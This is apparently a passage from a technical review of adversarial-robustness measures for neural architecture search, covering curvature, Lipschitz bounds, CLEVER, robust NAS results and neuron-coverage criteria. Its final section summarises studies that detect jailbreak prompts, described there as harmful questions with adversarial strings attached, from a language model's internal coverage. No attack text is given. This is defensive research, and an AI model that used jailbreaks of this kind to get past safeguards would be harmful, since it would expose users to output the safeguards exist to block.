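For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has more than nine million entries, so programs estimate only its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. If the gradient $g$ points in that direction, the worst perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$. For two networks with $\|g\| = 1$ and largest eigenvalues of 10 and 50, the loss rises by 0.15 and 0.35 respectively at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

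The evidence for this measure comes from *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which follows a path of weights from a network with standard training to one with adversarial training. Along the path, $\lambda_{\max}$ and the loss under attack rose and fell together. The paper's theorem assumes that the clean loss stays constant along the path, that the expansion above is accurate, and that the gradient aligns with the direction of greatest curvature.

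Every network on such a path has the same architecture. *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) uses $\lambda_{\max}$ to compare different architectures, which the theorem does not cover. Different architectures usually have different clean losses too.

### The layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz constant applies to every pair of inputs. It is the smallest number $L$ such that two outputs never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between their inputs. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so designers settle for an upper bound. If layer $i$ of a network with $D$ layers has constant $L_i$, then, as *LiST* (2026) sets out,

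$$L \le \prod_{i=1}^{D} L_i .$$

Suppose a network has two layers with Lipschitz constants 2 and 3, measuring distance by the largest change in any single value. The first layer turns a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ into a change of at most $2\varepsilon$, and the second turns that into at most $6\varepsilon$, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 6. Now suppose the correct class's score leads the runner-up's by 0.6. In the worst case, the correct class's score falls by $6\varepsilon$ and the runner-up's rises by $6\varepsilon$, which shrinks the gap by $12\varepsilon$. The label therefore cannot change if $12\varepsilon < 0.6$, or $\varepsilon < 0.05$.

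This guarantee is often very loose, because the product is exact only if every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. For example, the first layer might double one value and leave a second unchanged, while the next layer leaves the first unchanged and triples the second. The layer constants are still 2 and 3, but the network's true constant is 3, not 6, so the same gap of 0.6 is safe up to 0.1. The bound also gets looser with depth. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound above 3,300, so a deep design can look worse than a shallow one merely because its bound has more factors.

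Forcing the constant down also has a drawback, because a small constant smooths the function and reduces what it can express (*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, 2021).

### The CLEVER score

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates the steepest slope of the gap between the correct class score and another class score near one image, instead of bounding that slope everywhere. It draws random points around the image, computes the gap's gradient at each point, and records the steepest gradient in each batch. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope in the whole neighbourhood. The score is the gap at the image divided by that slope, so a gap of 0.6 and a slope of 4 give 0.15.

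A larger score suggests that an attacker needs a larger perturbation, but doesn't prove it, because random sampling can miss places where the network's output changes steeply. Sampling also makes the score vary between runs. When Chen and colleagues computed the score 100 times for each of three networks, the networks kept the same order in 90 of the runs.

CLEVER also takes more computation than it might seem. Chen and colleagues sampled 500 batches of 64 points around each of 100 images, which requires about 3.2 million gradient computations per score. An FGSM attack on 5,000 images requires 5,000 gradient computations. They chose CLEVER partly for its speed, but they were comparing it with methods that compute certified bounds.

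### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000, which can leave PGD without a gradient, also distorts two of these measures. The Jacobian becomes 1,000 times larger, so the network looks far more fragile. The Hessian makes it look far more robust on correctly classified images, because there it shrinks towards zero along with the gradient. The Lipschitz radius and the CLEVER score do not change, because they divide the gap by the slope, and the gap and slope grow by the same factor.

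Training with cross-entropy can change the scale of the scores as a side effect, and the resulting scale may differ between designs. An engineer who ranks designs by the Jacobian or the Hessian should therefore also compare their typical score gaps.

### How well the measures rank designs

A design loop needs a measure that ranks candidates correctly, and the usual test of this is Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of design pairs that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

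In the broadest test, Jung and colleagues computed the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian and the largest Hessian eigenvalue for all 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201. They computed both measures on ten batches of 256 images, with random starting weights and with trained weights. Both measures ranked the designs' robustness well for FGSM, and for other attacks at small budgets. The rankings became poor at larger budgets, especially for Auto-PGD, the adaptive version of PGD in AutoAttack.

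The measures did worst at 8/255, the budget that most CIFAR-10 evaluations use. This is probably partly because a derivative at the clean image describes only its immediate surroundings. It may also be partly because these networks had only standard training, so strong attacks at 8/255 push their accuracy close to zero and leave little real difference for any measure to predict.

The published figure for CLEVER is higher. Chen and colleagues took 100 networks from one large shared network trained on ImageNet and compared their CLEVER scores with their accuracy under FGSM. Kendall's correlation was 0.72, which means that the two measures ranked about 86% of pairs in the same order. But the attack was very weak. Its reported budget was 4/255 in the Euclidean norm, which is about a hundredth of a brightness step per value when spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image. Accuracy under such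 a small perturbation may differ little from clean accuracy, so CLEVER may have been predicting mostly clean accuracy.

Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested whether several weak measures work better in combination. A zero-cost proxy is a number computed from an untrained network, often with a single forward and backward pass, to predict its accuracy after training. They collected 15 for the NAS-Bench-201 designs, including the number of weights, the Jacobian norm and the Hessian eigenvalue. Two others proved important: jacov, which measures how similar the network's gradients are for different images, and snip, which estimates how much removing particular weights would change the loss.

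They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict accuracy from the proxies. The table gives $R^2$ on designs the forest had not seen, for CIFAR-10 and a budget of 1/255. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

| Predictors | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
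|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 proxies | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Most important proxy alone | 0.84 (jacov) | 0.41 (snip) | −0.31 (jacov) | 0.002 (jacov) | 0.16 (snip) |

A single proxy predicted clean accuracy fairly well but was useless for predicting accuracy under PGD or Auto-PGD. This result depends on the dataset. On ImageNet16-120, a set of small images in 120 classes, jacov alone reached 0.64 for Auto-PGD, slightly above its 0.61 for clean accuracy.

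Combining the proxies helped a great deal, but the forest that combines them learned from about 5,200 designs that had already been trained and attacked to measure their robust accuracy. In a new search space, an engineer would first have to train and attack a sample of designs, and Lukasik and colleagues do not show how small that sample could be.

These tests also don't show whether the measures predict how networks rank after adversarial training. Researchers can check this using the data set from *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, which contains adversarially trained networks from the same search space. Proxies designed specifically for robustness have also become fast. In *TRNAS*, Yang et al. (2025) searched a space of about $10^{20}$ networks in 0.02 GPU days, or roughly half an hour, using only initial weights. They report that the resulting design beat those of other robust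 search methods under white-box and black-box attacks.

### Searching for low curvature or a low Lipschitz constant

Mok and colleagues built their search, AdvRush, on DARTS. It adds a curvature penalty to the validation loss that guides the choice of operations:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\mathrm{val}} + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x + h z) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\| .$$

Here $z$ is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the gradient, the direction that FGSM uses, and $h$ is a fixed distance. If the loss is nearly linear along $z$, the two gradients are similar and the penalty is small. Comparing gradients avoids computing the Hessian. The search ran for 50 passes without the penalty, because curvature means little in an untrained network, then for 10 more with it.

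RACL, from *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (2020), constrains the network's Lipschitz constant. It treats each mixing weight as a random quantity with a log-normal distribution, so the weight's logarithm follows a bell curve. Products of such quantities are also log-normal, so RACL can approximate the distribution of the whole network's Lipschitz constant. The search can then require the constant to stay below a target with a chosen probability.

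Mok and colleagues compared both designs with several others after adversarially training them all in the same way on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PDARTS is a later variant of DARTS, and RobNet-free comes from a search that adversarially trained its candidates.

| Design | What guided the search | Weights (millions) | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
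| ResNet-18 | Designed by hand | 11.2 | 84.09 | 45.86 | 43.22 |
| DARTS | Clean loss | 3.3 | 85.17 | 50.45 | 46.79 |
| PDARTS | Clean loss | 3.4 | 85.37 | 51.32 | 48.52 |
| RobNet-free | Robust accuracy | 5.6 | 85.00 | 52.09 | 48.56 |
| RACL | Clean loss and Lipschitz constraint | 3.6 | 84.63 | 50.62 | 47.64 |
| AdvRush | Clean loss and curvature | 4.2 | 87.30 | 53.07 | 50.05 |

AdvRush leads under AutoAttack by about 1.5 percentage points. The "3.04% improvement" in Mok and colleagues' introduction is relative. RACL scores lower than PDARTS, whose search did not account for robustness, so the Lipschitz constraint brought no clear benefit in this comparison.

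It is less certain how much of AdvRush's lead comes from the curvature penalty. When Mok and colleagues ran plain DARTS for the same 60 passes, it found a design that scored 52.03% under 20-step PGD, a point below AdvRush, though its clean accuracy was three points lower. They also repeated the adversarial training with a different weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. AdvRush stayed first, with 54.61%, but the order of the others changed as DARTS rose to 53.14% and PDARTS fell to 50.07%. Changing this one setting moved the competing designs' scores by more than the margin between first and second place. The comparison also gives only one figure per design, with no spread over random seeds.

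### Searching with the Jacobian or a certified bound

DSRNA, a method by Hosseini and colleagues, subtracts a robustness term from the validation loss. In one version, the term is the negative of the Jacobian norm bound. In the other, it is a certified lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to change the label. To compute the certified bound, the program encloses each block of the network between two linear functions, scales them by the block's mixing weight, and chains them from input to output. The certified version took 4 GPU days to search on CIFAR-10, and the Jacobian version took one day or less.

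Under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, the certified version scored 59.93% and the Jacobian version 59.47%. The best competing design, PC-DARTS-ADV, scored 56.83%. It comes from a search that adversarially perturbs the mixing weights. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that changes the label, both versions scored about 63% and no competitor exceeded 48%. The advantage under PGD disappeared when Hosseini and colleagues transferred the designs to ImageNet, where the two versions scored 45.39% and 43.79% and PC-DARTS-ADV scored 46.59%.

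There are two reasons to be cautious about the CIFAR-10 figures. First, Hosseini and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or any other attack that works without gradients. They also list a clean accuracy of about 97.5% for the same designs. If the same trained networks produced both sets of figures, they would beat AdvRush by about ten points on clean images and more than six under PGD, a result remarkable enough to need a stronger test. Second, according to Chen and colleagues, the DSRNA networks were retrained with a Jacobian penalty. Such a penalty lowers the sensitivity of the weights whatever the architecture, and can also make gradient-based attacks less effective than they should be.

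### Searching with CLEVER

Chen and colleagues' method, REASON, searches variants of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differ in the number and width of their blocks and in input image size. The candidates take their weights from one large network that contains all the variants, so none needs its own training run. The search scores 150 random candidates for clean accuracy and CLEVER, fits a statistical model that predicts both scores from the design, and uses the model to choose 15 new candidates. It repeats this for 60 rounds, then returns the designs that no other candidate beats on both scores, leaving the engineer to choose the trade-off.

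The chosen network had a clean accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. Its accuracy was also higher under FGSM at 2/255 (43.1% vs. 33.9%) and under five steps of PGD at 4/255 (18.3% vs. 8.7%), but slightly lower under the Carlini–Wagner attack (7.4% vs. 9.8%). Five steps make a weak PGD attack, so the PGD results may overstate both networks' robustness.

After retraining with a Jacobian penalty, the REASON network scored 59.93% under PGD, which Chen and colleagues compared with 45.39% for DSRNA. They attacked the REASON network with a budget of 2/255. Their figures for DSRNA and the other competitors match those published earlier by Hosseini and colleagues, who state a PGD budget only for CIFAR-10, 8/255. If Hosseini and colleagues also used that budget on ImageNet, the REASON network faced a much weaker attack than its competitors did.

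A more informative experiment replaced CLEVER with accuracy under FGSM and left the rest of the search unchanged. The resulting network scored 43.0% under FGSM and 18.1% under PGD. Both scores were within about 0.2 points of the CLEVER-guided network's, a difference within sampling error on 50,000 validation images. CLEVER therefore did as well as a direct attack, but it was chosen to improve robustness to other attacks, and the experiment showed no visible gain there.

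Other comparisons between measures and attacks disagree. *A3D* (2022) found that the Jacobian generally led DARTS to the most robust designs, yet recommends using an attack as the score when resistance to attacks is the goal. Mok and colleagues, however, found that searching with FGSM or PGD losses produced designs that scored between 46% and 49% under 20-step PGD, well below AdvRush's 53%. They suspect that fitting clean and attacked images in turn disrupted the search. The best score to search on seems to depend on the search algorithm, so a measure that worked with one may not work with another.

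### Internal geometry

Other measures compare the values that a hidden layer produces for a clean image and for its attacked copy. If the two sets of values are close, the layer's representation of the image is stable. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) compared this kind of stability with accuracy in 48 small networks that classify handwritten digits. Three had standard training, and the other 45 came from three kinds of adversarial training, each with five budgets and three random seeds.

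All three kinds of attack take a single gradient step but scale it differently. FGSM moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$. The second attack scales the gradient to Euclidean length $\varepsilon$. The third, which Ismalej and colleagues call the $\ell_\infty$ attack, scales it so that only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by the full $\varepsilon$.

When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks lost the least accuracy and appeared the most robust. But geometric measures of their representations ranked them last of the three trained groups. At the largest budget, attacks moved their representations by an average of 0.233 times the typical distance between two clean images, more than in either other group. Only 30% of attacked images still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours. The FGSM-trained networks had the most stable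 representations.

Most of this disagreement probably arises because some tests were harder than others. At the same nominal budget, a network with standard training lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, so the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks had faced an easier attack. When Ismalej and colleagues used FGSM at the largest budget on all the networks, the one with standard training lost 85.6 points, the $\ell_\infty$-trained one 72.1 and the FGSM-trained one 32.6. Their representations moved by 0.414, 0.300 and 0.206 respectively, which ranks the three networks in the same order as their accuracy losses.

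The study cannot show whether geometry helps an engineer choose an architecture, because all 48 networks had the same one, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. It also used no multi-step attack. Measuring this kind of geometry saves little work, since the engineer has to generate the attacked images before measuring how far they move. Counting the PGD steps before the label changes, the one diagnostic that clearly separated Durgule's clothing networks, also saves little work, because the attack used to count them already gives the robust accuracy.

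## Coverage criteria and whether they track robustness

Software engineers judge how thoroughly they have tested a program partly by code coverage, the share of its lines or branches that the tests execute. The testing tool DeepXplore (2017) applied the idea to neural networks by measuring the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Many other coverage criteria have followed. Most would suit a design loop because they need only forward passes, with no attacks or gradients. But they are useful there only if coverage tracks robustness, and most of the evidence suggests that it does not.

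### What the criteria count

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and two test images produce these outputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Test B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.85 |

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test. For a test set $T$ and a set of neurons $N$,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : f(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|},$$

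where $f(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on test $x$. At a threshold of 0.5, test A activates neurons 1 and 4, and test B activates neurons 2 and 4. Together they activate three of the four, so coverage is 3/4.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, also define several finer criteria:

- For k-multisection coverage, the engineer records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data and divides that range into $k$ equal sections. Coverage is the share of all sections that the tests reach. With a range of 0 to 1 and five sections, neurons 1, 2 and 4 each reach two sections and neuron 3 reaches one, which gives 7/20.
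- Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range. Each neuron has one region above its range and one below, so four neurons have eight. Tests A and B reach none of them. If neuron 4 had never exceeded 0.8 in training, test B would reach one, for a coverage of 1/8. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions and would give 1/4.
- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the $k$ largest outputs in their layer on at least one test. With $k = 1$, neuron 1 leads on test A and neuron 4 on test B, which gives 2/4.

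Surprise adequacy measures how much the neurons' outputs on a test differ from their outputs on the training images. One version estimates how likely the test's outputs are, given the training outputs. Another uses the Euclidean distance between the two. If test A were the only training image, test B would be at a distance of $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2 + 0^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.87$. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values from zero to some upper limit into buckets and measures the share of buckets that contain at least one test.

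The layer-wise criterion NLC, short for Neural Coverage, uses no threshold or buckets. It measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread and how they vary together. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons,

$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)| ,$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(n_i,n_j)$ is the covariance of two neurons' outputs over the tests, or the variance when $i = j$. The network's score is the sum over its layers. In the example, the 16 absolute values add up to 0.49, so the layer scores about 0.031.

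Many of these scores reach their maximum after very few tests. In *DeepGini*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) ran 10,000 images of handwritten digits through LeNet-5, a small network with 258 neurons. At a threshold of 0.75, the whole set reached 84% neuron coverage, and 22 well-chosen images were enough to match it. Top-1 coverage took 86 images to reach its maximum. K-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron was the exception, taking 8,814. Once a test set includes those 22 images, neuron coverage can't measure how thorough the rest of the set is.

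### Why coverage does not determine robustness

Two networks can give the same label to every possible image and still have different coverage. Suppose neuron 2 has a ReLU activation, incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and an outgoing weight $v$. Multiply $w$ and $b$ by 10 and divide $v$ by 10. Since ReLU passes positive values on unchanged,

$$\frac{v}{10}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(10(w\cdot x + b)\big) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b),$$

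and the next layer receives exactly what it did before. The network's robust accuracy stays the same under any attack on its inputs. But neuron 2 now outputs 1.0 on test A and 7.0 on test B. The table shows how this changes each score, assuming a training range of 0 to 1 for every neuron before the change.

| Score on tests A and B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
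| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| Five-section coverage | 7/20 | 7/20 |
| Boundary coverage | 0/8 | 0/8 |
| Top-1 coverage | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Distance of B from A | 0.87 | 6.03 |
| NLC | 0.031 | 0.72 |

Multiplying a neuron's output by a positive factor does not affect neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, because the neuron still fires on the same inputs. The k-multisection and boundary criteria are also unaffected, because the training range scales by the same factor as the outputs. Top-k coverage is affected because it compares neurons with each other, so enlarging one changes the ranking. Euclidean distance and NLC are affected because both depend directly on the size of the outputs. By choosing a different factor for each neuron, an engineer could set neuron coverage at any fixed positive threshold to 0, 1/4, 2/4 or 3/4 without changing any predictions.

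Adding neurons can change even the coverage scores that rescaling leaves unchanged. Four extra neurons with zero incoming weights and zero bias output zero on every image, so adding them doesn't change the network's labels, but it lowers neuron coverage at a threshold of zero from 3/4 to 3/8. This is a particular problem when comparing architectures, because widening a layer also changes the number of neurons in the denominator.

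Robustness can also change while coverage stays the same. Suppose an engineer raises the bias of the "cat" score in the last layer until the network labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat". The hidden neurons' outputs don't change, so their coverage stays the same, but robust accuracy becomes 10%.

These examples rule out a fixed relation between coverage and robustness, but not a statistical one. Ordinary training does not rescale neurons arbitrarily, so coverage might still rise and fall with robustness among networks trained in practice.

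### The study of 100 networks

In 2019, Dong and colleagues looked for a relation between coverage and robustness. They trained 14 architectures from four families (LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet) on handwritten digits, and also trained all but the three LeNets on CIFAR-10. They attacked each of these 25 networks with FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and JSMA, which changes the few pixels that most influence the prediction. For each attack, they added the successful adversarial images to the training set and retrained the network, which gave 75 more networks.

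They then computed 25 metrics. Eight measured coverage and two measured robustness (the CLEVER score and the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound). The others described the attacks and the effects of retraining. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours, most of them spent computing the metrics.

To see whether coverage tracks robustness across networks, Dong and colleagues measured every network's coverage on the same test images, as a designer would when comparing candidates on a fixed test set. Kendall's rank correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage also had the higher CLEVER score in only about 36% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz bound. On CIFAR-10, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and likelihood-based surprise also correlated negatively with CLEVER.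 The only positive correlation was a weak one between strong neuron activation coverage and CLEVER on CIFAR-10.

For each retrained network, they also compared the coverage gained by adding adversarial images to the test set with the change in estimated robustness. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-k coverage on CIFAR-10, where larger gains in coverage went with smaller gains in CLEVER. On CIFAR-10, the improvement in CLEVER did have a moderate positive correlation with how well retraining preserved the original network's correct answers.

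Using several coverage criteria together would probably add little, because the criteria rose and fell in two groups. Neuron, k-multisection, top-k and both versions of surprise coverage formed one group, and boundary and strong activation coverage formed the other.

### Weak points in the design

The study relied on estimates of robustness and did not compare the networks by robust accuracy. To save time, Dong and colleagues computed CLEVER for GoogLeNet on only 50 images. The Lipschitz bound partly ranks networks by depth, so a lack of correlation with the bound is weak evidence about robustness.

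The retraining also used fixed sets of images made by attacking the original network, whereas adversarial training generates new images as the weights change. Retraining may therefore have added little real robustness for coverage to predict. The number of added images also varied, because the sets included only images from successful attacks. On digits, JSMA succeeded on 89% of attempts against LeNet networks but 25% against VGG, so a larger coverage gain may partly reflect more images.

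The small negative correlations are hard to interpret. The 44 networks on CIFAR-10 are four versions each of 11 architectures, so they are not 44 independent observations. Eight coverage criteria, four robustness scores (CLEVER used three norms) and two data sets give up to 64 correlations, of which about three could appear significant at the 5% level by chance. The correlations also differed between network families, with GoogLeNet networks often showing the opposite pattern to LeNet and VGG.

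The study is therefore poor evidence that high coverage harms robustness, but it counts against using coverage to rank architectures. Any strong positive relation should have appeared across such different networks.

### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

Yang and colleagues examined retraining more directly by replicating an earlier study by Yan and others, using four image data sets and networks of up to 56 layers. Their coverage-driven tool, DeepHunter, randomly rotates, blurs, brightens or otherwise changes images, and keeps the misclassified ones that increase coverage. They built a series of training sets with steadily higher coverage and retrained the original network on each. None of their quality metrics, which included the misclassification rate on adversarial images, improved steadily with coverage.

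To separate the effect of coverage from that of training on failures, Yang and colleagues also retrained some networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and others on misclassified images that did not. If coverage made a test more valuable, the first group should have done better. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 metrics, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

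PGD and FGSM found significantly more failures than DeepHunter. Yang and colleagues cite Harel-Canada and others, who added a reward for raising neuron coverage to PGD and found that it became worse at producing adversarial examples. Trying to raise coverage can therefore make it harder to find errors.

Networks adversarially retrained with FGSM or PGD did worse on DeepHunter's images than the original networks (p = 0.024). These failures remained when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, such as brightness and noise, and excluded rotation and blur. One likely reason is that the tests may use a different threat model from the attacks, since brightening a whole image can exceed a small per-pixel budget. An engineer who cares about such changes should test for them separately, whether or not the tests raise coverage.

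One explanation for coverage's poor record as a target, from *NCCR* (2025), is that different neurons respond to different classes, so a network can work correctly with many neurons inactive on any one image. In the paper's analysis, images of the same class produced very similar outputs on the same neuron, and no image activated nearly all the neurons. The paper argues against raising coverage blindly and proposes measuring how much coverage changes instead.

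### Scoring tests by uncertainty or loss

Some researchers responded to these results by replacing coverage with a score for each individual test. DeepGini, the method of Feng and colleagues, ranks tests by how uncertain the network is about them. If the network gives class $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the score is

$$\xi = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

DeepGini gives 0.64 to an image with class probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and 0.34 to one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. An engineer with a limited labelling budget would therefore label the first image before the second. On the digits, Feng and colleagues measured how early each ranking placed the misclassified images, on a scale where 1 is the best possible order. DeepGini scored 0.984, while rankings by coverage scored between 0.02 and 0.66. They also found that retraining on the images DeepGini ranked highest improved accuracy more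 than retraining on images chosen by coverage.

Uncertainty is a less reliable guide to adversarial errors because a strong attack often makes a network confidently wrong. DeepGini, which scores tests by uncertainty, gives class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 a score of only about 0.02, whichever class is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *RobOT* that DeepGini often selected tests with relatively low loss. They proposed choosing tests by loss instead, by analogy with adversarial training.

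Their main score, first-order loss, estimates whether an attacker could still raise the loss within the budget. Let $x_0$ be the clean image, $x^t$ the test made from it, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x^t$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget,

$$c(x^t) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - (x^t - x_0)\cdot g .$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, the loss gradient is $(2, -1)$ and each pixel can change by at most 0.1. A test image whose pixels have moved by $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ scores $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$, because no permitted move would raise the loss further if the gradient stays constant. A clean image with the same gradient scores 0.3. A low score therefore suggests that the attack has reached a local maximum of the loss within the permitted range.

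For Euclidean budgets, Wang and colleagues use $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, which omits the second term because their derivation centres the budget on the test instead of the clean image. A test at the edge of the budget can then get a high (poor) score even when the attacker cannot improve on it. Gradient masking can also produce a low score, since a zero gradient gives the best possible value, zero, in both versions.

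Even so, choosing tests by loss worked better than choosing them by coverage. Wang and colleagues gave their loss-guided method and ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool, 20 minutes each to generate tests, then retrained networks on those tests. Their method improved robustness by an average of 51.1% across four data sets, compared with 34.2% for ADAPT, although ADAPT generated about 30% more tests. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 27.4% and 20.5%.

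Those gains probably overstate the improvement in robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues scored networks on FGSM and PGD images and appear to have used one fixed set for each data set, so the attacks would not have targeted the retrained weights. On CIFAR-10, FGSM moved each pixel by about 2.5/255 and PGD by at most about 4/255, well below the usual 8/255. The comparison with ADAPT is more informative than the absolute gains because both methods were evaluated on the same test. However, it compares ways of choosing training images, and the architecture stayed the same throughout.

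### Coverage of decision paths

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, changed coverage to count paths through a network. In a program, a path is the sequence of branches that an input follows. To find a similar path in a network, they trace a prediction backwards through the layers, estimate how much each neuron contributed, and keep the most important neurons in each layer. They group similar paths from the training images, then score a test set by how many different paths, or different activation levels along those paths, its images exercise.

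The paths capture neurons that affect the prediction. When Xie and colleagues set the outputs of the neurons on an image's path to zero, the prediction changed in 98.9% of cases on average. They also built sets of 1,000 test images and replaced 1% to 10% of each set with misclassified or PGD-attacked images. Path coverage tended to rise as they added more of these images, and it rose more steadily than the older criteria did. Boundary coverage was the least stable, and k-multisection coverage sometimes fell when adversarial images replaced ordinary ones.

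Path coverage also tracked how evenly the network's predictions were spread across classes. For one of its two variants, the correlation averaged about 0.87 with sets of 500 images. In these experiments, path coverage described a test set better than neuron coverage did. But the experiments all varied the tests on a given network, so they don't show whether a network with higher path coverage is harder to attack, which a designer would need to know.

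### NLC and the 2026 review

Yuan and others introduced the coverage criterion NLC in 2023 to meet eight requirements they set. They wanted a criterion to describe continuous outputs without dividing them up, account for correlations between neurons, and reflect both the distribution of a layer's outputs and its density. It also had to be able to use knowledge from the training data, run as matrix operations, update with little computation as tests arrive, and have no settings to tune. In their experiments, NLC outperformed the earlier criteria.

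*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC lacks more basic properties, such as never decreasing when tests are added. If two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes both original tests.

Yuan and others keep the score from falling by ignoring any test that would lower it, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25, then to 62.5 after +10 and −10. If +10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and stays there. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times and found gaps between the highest and lowest scores of up to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and 10.42% on ImageNet. A designer comparing two networks by NLC would at least need to use the same image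 order for both.

A larger problem is that NLC adds up the layers' scores. In every network that Kim and colleagues tested, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so changes in earlier layers barely affected it. They recommend reporting each layer separately. NLC also has no maximum, so an engineer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

Adding absolute covariances also hides how the neurons are related. Kim and colleagues give the example

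$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries in both matrices sum to 16, but in the first, neuron 2 varies with each of its neighbours, while in the second, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is uncorrelated with either. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant, which is 56 for the first and 48 for the second. However, a single neuron that never varies, such as neuron 3 in the four-neuron example, makes the determinant zero for the whole layer. The determinant also doesn't solve the problems with added tests and ordering.

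The review also questions the evidence for NLC. Yuan and others assumed that a good criterion should give the ordinary test set a higher score than a smaller set of slightly perturbed images that the network still classified correctly. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a training setup and found that the ordinary set exposed 44 of them and the perturbed set 46. Two extra faults are too few to show that the perturbed set is better, but they cast doubt on the assumed order. High coverage and a high error count are also different goals, because a set made up only of adversarial images might reveal many errors while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested.

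### Coverage on language models

A large language model's size limits which coverage criteria an engineer can compute on it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, ruled out k-multisection and boundary coverage because recording each neuron's range over all the training data would take too long. Storing the internal values for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. They kept neuron coverage, top-k coverage, a criterion that counts clusters of outputs, and NLC without its initial pass over the training data. The two criteria they ruled out are the ones that avoid the rescaling problem by using the training range.

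Coverage differed significantly between ordinary queries and jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce harmful output it would otherwise refuse. A detector using the model's internal activity classified queries correctly 93.61% of the time on average. In a preliminary analysis of Llama-2-7b-chat, jailbreaks and harmful queries that the model refused formed one group in the early layers and separated in later ones.

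This is useful for spotting suspicious inputs, but the difference may partly reflect unusual wording. The jailbreaks in the preliminary analysis, for instance, were harmful questions with adversarial strings attached. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of effect by comparing inputs that cause errors with inputs that contain only noise. Across five language models and four tasks, the error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. They conclude that most of the extra coverage came from the inputs being new and had little to do with the errors they caused.

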